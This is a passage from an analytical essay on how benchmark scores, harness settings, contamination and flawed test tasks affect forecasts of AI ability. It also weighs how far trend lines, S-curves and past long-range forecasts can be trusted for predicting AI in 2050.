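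Other critics look for meaning in the text or in the reader. William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued in 1946 that an author's intention is not the right standard for judging a poem, and in 1967 Roland Barthes wrote that a text's unity lies in its readers and not in its origin. People find meaning in ballads without knowing who wrote them. If a story makes a reader see her father differently, learning that a machine wrote it would not undo what she gained.

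The comparison with the sea also fits language models poorly, because they learn from what people have written. Their sentences about grief draw heavily on the writing of people who were grieving. Usually someone has also asked for the story, chosen it from several drafts and changed parts of it, as Takinouchi did, and that person's intention may be enough to give the story meaning. Knapp and Michaels's argument applies best to stories that a machine writes unprompted and no person selects or edits, which are rare so far.

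The scandals show that readers care who wrote a story. This doesn't prove that the meaning depends on the author, because people may simply think it unfair for machines to compete in secret. Even an openly machine-written novel can bother people. In the *Prospect* magazine article *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, Dancey-Downs objects to a French prize for such novels, even though nobody would be deceived.

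A blind test can show whether readers can identify the machine's story, which story they prefer, and whether they find themes in it that they still think about a month later. It can't settle the argument about authorship, because it hides who wrote each story. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether people would value a story less after learning that a machine wrote it, for the same reason. Testing that would require telling some readers who wrote each story. A test of single stories, blind or not, also can't show whether machine-written stories resemble one another.

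If meaning requires a human life, then by definition machines will never write meaningful fiction. The claim is a testable forecast if it means that experienced readers will find machine fiction thinner than good human fiction. Experts no longer find this for single pages when someone else supplies the content, but they probably still would for many complete stories. Experts judged ChatGPT's stories poor, and only about two years later they preferred the trained models' prose. The two studies set different tasks, so a rate of progress can't be calculated from them, but the gap now looks unlikely to last another 24 years. Machine stories could remain similar to one another even after the writing improves, because readers who get one good story at a time have little reason to complain about the similarity.

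## Whether benchmark scores measure the abilities being forecast

Forecasters prefer to track mathematics and programming partly because a program can mark the answers, whereas fiction has no agreed score. When they extend the trend in these scores, they make two inferences. The first is that if models solve more of a fixed set of tasks each year, they are getting better at the ability the test was designed to measure. The second is that models with more of that ability will also do better at real work that needs it.

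The first step fails if the model's training data included the test items or their answers, which researchers call contamination. It also fails if the items are faulty, so that right answers count as wrong or wrong ones as right. Sometimes software around the model does part of the work, but the score is attributed to the model alone. The second step can fail even when a score is sound, because benchmark builders have to pick tasks that they can mark easily.

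FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished problems from Epoch AI, illustrates this last difficulty. Every problem has a definite answer, which the model submits in a specified form. Research mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking and explain their proofs to colleagues, and the benchmark tests neither. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the complexity of the real world. METR's tasks are also biased toward well-defined problems. Still, solving such problems is a large part of mathematics, so a high score on FrontierMath is better evidence that a model can do research than passing the bar exam is that someone can do a lawyer's daily work.

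### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% later that year, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from early 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems. Astra then solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A test is saturated when the top systems score too high for it to distinguish between them.

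Other benchmarks have had similarly short lives.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 97.6% (corrected set) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 0.37% | 62.7% | under 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-2, yearly competition | 24% | 91% | about a year |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 23% | 80% | 8 months |

The early ARC-AGI-3 score is from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored highest of the models tested at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The ARC-AGI-2 scores in Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, are from small teams whose systems had to run offline.

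Part of the rise on FrontierMath came from repairs to the test. An audit found errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers, and fixing them raised scores but left the rankings much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 problems on the old set. In the extreme case, where no model could get credit for any of the 19 flawed problems, those 18 answers came from at most 31 sound problems, so its real success rate was already at least 58%. The rise to 97.6% is steep whether measured from that rate or from the original score.

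Contamination is a worry here too, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI was using, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it has, they should do better on those, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the withheld problems. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has all the problems but only some of the solutions, and the model did somewhat better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Neither difference is statistically significant, so these results are only mildly reassuring.

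When a benchmark saturates, researchers write a harder one, and the trend line breaks. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. The same model solves nearly all of another set of research-level problems. Both percentages depend on which problems people chose, and neither measures how much of mathematics the model has mastered.

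### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of programming ability. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the official fix, and must write its own fix. It succeeds if its code passes two groups of hidden tests, one checking that the reported problem is solved and the other that everything that worked before still works. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed fair.

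The best score then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every flaw they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks.

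In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests call a function named get_annotation, which isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. For example, one programmer had fixed three faults at once and the tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only the third.

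The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI audited, and the 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the other tasks are sound, a superb programmer with no inside knowledge could score only about 84%. The best models were already close to that limit, much as the best classifiers were on ImageNet, which has some wrong labels. The audit was better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 tended to fail.

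A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the official fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

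To see how often models had already seen the benchmark's tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the report for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited both when given little more than a task's ID number. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed them. The test shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

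OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. After auditing that benchmark too, OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Human engineers put the number at 249.

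The best-scoring model on SWE-bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed about 144. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the task left out. OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people trust because it sells some of the models they rank, but it published enough examples from the SWE-bench Verified audit for others to check the audit's main complaints.

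### ARC-AGI-3 with and without memory

Between March and September 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness rose from 0.37% to 62.7%. A harness is the software around a model that determines what tools it can use and what it remembers between moves. GPT-6 Astra achieved the 62.7%, and on the same day ARC Prize published a score of 99.9% for Astra with a different harness. The gap between the two scores comes from the harness and does not show further progress. ARC Prize set Astra's reasoning effort lower for the 99.9%, but at maximum effort Astra scored 98.6% with that harness, compared with 62.7% with the standard one.

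OpenAI found in July that changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. With the new settings, the model kept its reasoning, summarised old material instead of losing it, and produced about a sixth as much output.

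Astra's results follow the same pattern. With OpenAI's settings, it scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. In these games, remembering earlier conclusions helped more than thinking harder about each move. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

Whether this counts as the model's own ability depends on what the harness contains. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, accepts general settings that every customer can use, but rules out software that people build for the benchmark or that contains knowledge of its format. An earlier experiment supports his distinction. With a custom harness that people had built by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its builders knew and 0% on an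 unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's report on the benchmark's launch. The harness contained the builders' solution to the first game, which didn't help with the second. OpenAI's settings give the model only its own earlier thoughts.

Forecasters who want to know what AI systems can do should probably give more weight to the 99.9%, since a person who forgot everything after each move would also play badly. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which is also the only fair way to compare companies. Faisal reports that by December the standard scores were 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. With their makers' settings, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%.

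The worst choice is to compare scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that many reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain for one generation of models.

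### Sudden and smooth progress

The way researchers turn results into a score can also make steady progress look like a leap. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then scores rose sharply. If important abilities arrive like this, forecasters won't be able to predict them from trend lines.

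Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly right answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the improvement was smooth.

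If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right with probability *p*, and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right, out of 20 | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

When a model's accuracy on each step of a 20-step task rises from 90% to 99%, it gets fewer than two more steps right on average, but it goes from usually failing the task to usually completing it. A forecaster who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, which they could have predicted by recording correct steps. The jump still matters to an employer, who can't use a task with only 18 of its 20 steps done correctly.

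The scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3 has a similar effect. A model that completes a level scores (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1. If it needs ten times as many actions as the human player it is measured against, it scores 1%. If it needs three times as many, it scores 11%, and if it needs the same number, 100%. If a model's efficiency improved at a constant rate, its score would stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. Some of the sharp rise in scores in 2026 probably comes from this formula, though the models also began to finish games that no earlier model had finished.

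Later work suggests that the choice of scoring rule doesn't explain every sudden jump in scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text instead of by their size. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. Forecasters can avoid some surprises by choosing a smoother measure, but they can't count on having one for every ability.

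### High scores and finished work

Even an accurate score on a programming test may not translate into more software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

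A bottleneck could produce figures like these. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and design, review and testing take the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else stays the same, the total time falls to

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, and the number of releases rises by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise it by only 56%. The 36% is an invented number that happens to fit, and coding activity is not quite the same as speed, but the limit applies to any job in which AI does one part and people do the others. The flat downloads may mean that many of the extra releases were of little interest to anyone.

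METR tested how AI affects programmers' speed in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models they used, could solve over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The trial was small, and the models are now old. METR's later data suggested a speed-up, but the comparison was unreliable because many programmers by then refused to do some tasks without AI.

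High scores can also reflect practice on one type of test. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, about four times the previous record, which ARC Prize attributed to better reasoning. But Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games was public. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested it on his own private puzzle games, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less on those. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits a model that had trained on similar puzzles, though his results can't establish how Anthropic trained it. Such training is legitimate and makes a model better at these puzzles, but the score then overestimates how well it would handle something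 new.

GPT-6 Astra's gains were also uneven, so its improvement on ARC-AGI-3 was a poor guide to its results on other tests. The Next Web reports that it scored 61 on a broad index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse than that model on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance.

### Low scores and the next few years

The main argument that benchmark scores understate future abilities is that low scores have risen quickly. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls that in 2021 OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model got 55% on a set of simple word problems, on which children between nine and twelve had scored 60%. Two years later OpenAI's best model solved those problems easily, and by autumn 2026 the company had reported solutions to hundreds of open problems. The 2021 score correctly showed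 that the model was bad at mathematics, but it was a very poor guide to the next five years.

Some low scores also look worse than they are. Sol scored 38.3% on the public set of ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on that set. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but the score also depends on how efficiently they do it. Flawed tasks and a harness that discards a model's reasoning lower scores further, whereas contamination raises them.

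GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 0.43% for the previous model. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto remarked that extending the line "the way the AI guys like to do" would show the benchmark saturated by the end of the year. He was half mocking the method, but the extrapolation turned out nearly right for the standard harness and entirely right with OpenAI's settings. A low score doesn't guarantee a quick rise, though. Accuracy on pictures altered to fool a classifier has changed very little in years.

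The two cases are compatible, because one is about what today's models contribute to finished work and the other is about the models that will replace them. A model that scores 98% may still be unable to do a mathematician's job, and a score of 3% today is weak evidence that no model will do that job for decades. Sceptics still have to decide in advance which results would change their minds. If they dismiss every success on a test because it is only a test, they can't recognise progress until a machine is already doing the work.

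Open problems avoid some of these difficulties. A model cannot have memorised the solution to an unsolved conjecture, and the proof checker Lean can verify a proof without a human judge. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of the application of known ones. Such tests are much harder to build outside mathematics, because nobody has an automatic way to check whether a new treatment plan or legal strategy is good. People will therefore have to judge the results for most of the work that forecasts of strong AI cover.

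## How far ahead a trend line can be trusted

Even with a perfect measure of AI's abilities, forecasters would have to extend the trend line by 24 years to reach 2050. The best evidence on how well such extensions work comes from other technologies, because people have recorded their costs for decades.

### How the error grows

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The shocks are permanent, so one bad year shifts the cost in all later years.

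A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes, then extends it from today's cost. After *t* years, *t* new shocks have accumulated, which adds *tK*² to the expected squared error. The estimated drift was also slightly wrong, because it came from only *m* noisy years, and that mistake grows with every year of the forecast. It adds *t*²*K*²/*m*. The typical error is therefore

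*K* × √(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

If the forecaster must also estimate *K* from the same data, the error is larger by the same factor at every distance.

With seven years of data, about the length of METR's record of time horizons, the typical error is 1.6*K* after two years and 10.3*K* after 24 years. New shocks cause 78% of the squared error at two years, but misestimating the drift causes 77% of it at 24 years. A longer record therefore helps distant forecasts most, and with 33 years of data the 24-year error falls to 6.4*K*.

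Because these are errors in a logarithm, they put the forecast off by a factor. For solar panels, *K* is about 0.15, so a forecaster with seven years of prices would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.3 after two years and 4.7 after 24 years.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from past dates, using only the six years of data before each date. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The simple model ignores the fact that good years tend to follow good years. A version that allows for this matched the errors well, though Farmer and Lafond had chosen the strength of the effect to fit them. In the longest forecasts, progress was slightly slower than predicted.

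This is a good record for such a simple method, but the choice of technologies makes it look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and a forecaster in its early years would not have known to leave it out.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, compared forecasts based on the date with forecasts based on how much of a product the industry had made so far. The forecasts based on production were only slightly better, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction. Similarly, forecasts of AI's abilities based on computing power could be only slightly better than those based on the date, and could miss in the same direction.

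AI benchmark scores fit a random-walk model poorly. The model requires a unit whose meaning stays the same, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity, but researchers often replace an AI benchmark with different tasks after only a year or two. A percentage score also can't rise above 100, while a random walk has no upper limit. METR's time horizon fits better because it also has no upper limit, but METR has changed its tasks too.

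The model can still be applied to the time horizon, but its formula only describes how far a continuing trend might deviate and sets no ceiling on it. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improve faster are also noisier. Extending that pattern to a time horizon that doubles every seven months, faster than anything in the data, gives a *K* of about 0.92. The typical error is then about two doublings after two years and 14 after 24 years. But the trend itself adds 41 doublings in 24 years, so even if the true number were 14 lower, models that can now do a week's work would be completing tasks that take a person about 3.5 million working years.

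### Curves that agree until they bend

Growth that meets a limit often follows an S-curve, which gets steeper and then levels off. In the most common version, the logistic curve, a quantity *y* grows at the relative rate *k*(1 − *y*/*L*), where *L* is the ceiling. While *y* is small compared with *L*, this rate is almost constant and the growth looks exponential.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant of the S-curve that is exactly exponential until it is halfway to its ceiling. The table applies this curve to a hypothetical ability that starts at 1 in 2019 and doubles every year.

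| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2026 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 2030 | 944 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| 2040 | 1,000 | 946,000 | 2.1 million |
| 2050 | 1,000 | 1 million | 2.1 billion |

The curves are identical until almost 2028, so a forecaster in 2026 could not tell them apart even with perfect measurements. An ordinary logistic curve slows slightly from the start, so a forecaster could in principle work out its ceiling. But with a ceiling of a million, the growth rate in 2026 would be lower by only about one part in 8,000, and no measure of AI is nearly that precise.

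Sandberg and colleagues find that people who fit S-curves to early data tend to put the bend close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. He was right about the American peak, but world production kept rising, while a growing number of papers announced that its peak was near. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed study predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total, but the count was at least ten times higher by September 2021.

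Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to AI progress in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, using METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. Growth on their logistic curve starts to slow on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published it. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when growth starts to slow, so theirs implied that horizons would level off at no more than about 7 hours, twice the horizon of GPT-5, which came out two months after that date. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and the bottom of METR's range, 8.5 hours, was also above the implied ceiling.

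Ge and colleagues also tried a more complex model, which multiplies an S-curve for basic language models by another for training in step-by-step reasoning. Its forecast stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. Both the forecast and the trend were already too low by April 2026, since doubling GPT-5's time horizon every seven months gives less than 8 hours by then.

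Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show that an exponential is a fragile conclusion, not to make a rigorous forecast. They accept that the data alone can't rule out either an exponential or a curve that bends. The new measurements can't either, because a later bend would fit them too.

Their simple curve also depends heavily on how it was fitted. They minimised the error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised the error in its logarithm. An error of five minutes is small relative to GPT-5's horizon but longer than GPT-4's whole horizon, so their method mostly fits the curve to the last few models. So few points are very little evidence for a bend.

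A trend can also outlast the techniques behind it. American oil production declined for decades after 1970, then fracking took it past the old peak in 2018. Computing kept getting cheaper as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to integrated circuits. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several S-curves that bend at different times grows roughly exponentially until the last bend, though growth slows as each curve levels off. In their account, reasoning supplied a new curve for AI when larger models had begun to bring smaller gains.

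Suppose each new technique makes AI a hundred times better over five years and then stops helping. Five techniques in a row would sustain the trend for 25 years and make AI ten billion times better. If the third never came, progress would stop after ten years, with AI 10,000 times better. A forecaster in 2026 can study the techniques that exist but has to guess how many more will come, because a curve fitted to past progress doesn't show this.

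The growth could also be faster than exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers hyperbolic growth, which would become infinite on a definite date. Most people who use such models expect the curve to stop matching reality before then, and it may turn out to have been the start of an S-curve. If the S-curve's ceiling is very high, ability could increase enormously while the hyperbola fits, even if that is only a short time.

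*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, concedes that all exponentials do technically become S-curves eventually, but calls this common reply to forecasts of rapid progress an annoying talking point. The reply doesn't establish how capable AI will be when progress levels off. If that level is well above human ability, strong AI could still arrive exactly when the exponential predicted.

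### What to extend

A forecaster has to choose what to measure before choosing a curve. On ImageNet, the best classifiers' error with five guesses fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 1.2% in 2021. Accuracy rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, a trend that would reach 100% within another year. The error halved about every two and a half years, and if that continued, it would leave roughly three mistakes in a million pictures by 2050. From the same data, a forecaster tracking accuracy would see a field that is nearly finished, or stuck on its last one per cent, while one tracking error would expect decades of steady improvement.

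Other measures lead even further apart.

| What the forecaster extends | Record so far | Forecast for 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Near 100% on many tests | Slightly better versions of today's tools |
| Logarithm of the error | Halves every few years on some tasks | Very reliable tools for the same tasks |
| Task length | Doubles every seven months or faster | Projects as long as a career, well before 2050 |
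| Spending | Up 77% in a year at four large firms | Impossible sums, so the trend must end sooner |
| Arrival of new skills | From unreliable arithmetic to open conjectures in five years | Much of what AI can't do now, in an unknown order |

Each of these is a defensible way to read the same history, but they suit different questions. Accuracy works for a fixed task such as naming objects, and its known ceiling makes an S-curve much safer to fit. Task length has room to grow, but extending the trend assumes that a year-long project is only a harder version of a day's work. Spending measures effort, so a forecaster needs a separate argument to link it to ability. The arrival of new skills is closest to what people mean by strong AI, but it has no unit, so nobody can calculate a forecast error for it as Farmer and Lafond do for costs.

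A forecaster who picks the measure after seeing the graphs can get almost any answer. One safeguard is to check whether other measures lead to the same conclusion. Task length, falling error rates and the arrival of new skills all lead to the forecast that AI will do much more software work in 2050 than it does today. It is hard to get the forecast that AI in 2050 will be a slightly better version of today's tools from any measure in the table except accuracy.

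### Forecasts made decades ahead

In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years. Sixty-one years later they still can't, so he allowed less than a third of the time needed. But people remember his prediction because it failed so badly, and a few famous failures are poor evidence about forecasters in general.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. This is suspicious, because twenty years is soon enough to interest people but far enough away that few will hold the forecaster to it. The pattern doesn't show that all such predictions are worthless, since if human-level AI ever arrives, anyone who predicted it "in twenty years" twenty years earlier will have been right.

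Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had read one column as showing who was an expert, but it recorded how people had arrived at their predictions. They agreed that the finding was an error.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been in any field. He looked for studies that had graded large collections of these forecasts, and commissioned another. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of the studies, partly because some forecasts were ambiguously worded. For example, a 1964 forecast said that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether this would include a machine that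 does well on IQ tests but can do nothing else.

Precise forecasts can also be hard to grade. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so whether the forecast counts as wrong or impressive depends on how strict the grader is.

Muehlhauser found that forecasters seldom said how confident they were, which usually makes it impossible to check their calibration. Judging their accuracy also requires knowing how hard the questions were, because anyone can be right often by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still be above 5 billion in ten years. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

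In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that reviewers judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. He attributed the higher share in those fields to their long, steady trends. However, the reviewers knew how things had turned out, and many items were loosely worded.

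The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking political experts questions with a fixed set of answers, which let him compare them with random guessing. The long-term results he published in 2005 mostly covered forecasts of three to five years. Accuracy declined towards chance over that period, but less than Muehlhauser had assumed. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy evidently depends on the subject of the forecast as well as the time span.

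The programmer Dan Luu graded futurists' predictions that were old enough to check. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of futurists to avoid choosing people by their record. Several had made too few clear predictions to score. Luu judged 7% of Kurzweil's predictions to be correct, 3% of Michio Kaku's and 10% of those by Patrick Dixon, a British writer on business trends.

Kurzweil claims 86% accuracy for his predictions. Luu arrived at 7% using the list of predictions that an article had cited in support of that claim. A gap this large must come mostly from how generously each of them read the predictions, so neither percentage is much use without the grader's notes.

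Some of Kurzweil's predictions were wrong however generously they are graded. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu points out that the real rate was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that growth had been roughly linear for decades, so Kurzweil had extended an acceleration that was not in the data.

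For comparison, Luu graded some people he remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50% right and the economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, but Caplan mostly bet against other people's bold claims, which is much easier. Luu concludes that detailed knowledge of a subject works better than applying one big idea to everything. This is plausible, but his evidence is weak because, as he admits, he picked the successful forecasters from memory.

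### Judging a forecast for 2050 before 2050

People can learn something about a 2050 forecast long before 2050, most easily by checking predictions with earlier dates that rest on the same reasoning. If one account of AI progress gave a 50% chance to something that has since happened, and a rival account gave it 5%, the event favours the first account by ten to one. Someone who had considered the two accounts equally likely, and was sure that one of them was right, should now give the first a 91% chance. If both accounts had given the event the same chance, it would make no difference, however impressive it was. This makes Brooks's dated list valuable even to people who dispute his grades.

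Early success is better evidence about a trend's speed than about where it ends. In the table of three curves, a forecaster who assumed any of the ceilings would have a perfect record in 2027. Under the error formula, a forecast made in 2022 from seven years of data has a typical error nearly five times as large for 2050 as for 2026, so a forecast that looks excellent now can still fail badly.

A forecaster's reasons can be checked separately from the date. Cotra set out her inputs one by one, so other people could find the mistake in her figure for algorithms and recalculate the date. LeCun predicted that chatbots would not learn from text that things on a table move with it. When they did learn this, it counted against his reason for doubting them as well as his prediction. But a forecaster can be right about the part that is easy to measure and wrong about what follows from it. Moravec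 was nearly right about processing power but wrong that human-level AI would arrive by 2010.

Many forecasts for 2050 give no earlier dates and little mechanism, but we can still ask whether the forecaster would have expected the world of 2026. Slime Mold Time Mold wrote that we "might" have decent chatbots by 2050, and people who are unsure of something within 28 years can't have thought it likely within one. Hoel did expect fluent machines, so ChatGPT should have surprised him less. The same question applies to bold forecasts, since anyone who believed in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary should be surprised that hospitals still employ them.

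Someone other than the forecaster should apply this test, because people tend to remember having expected whatever happened. What the forecaster wrote at the time is better evidence than their memory, especially if a grader works out what it implied before looking up the outcome. The grader should also ask what the surprise was about. The early arrival of chatbots is strong evidence against Slime Mold Time Mold's judgement of language models, but it has little bearing on their forecast that robots will become household goods.
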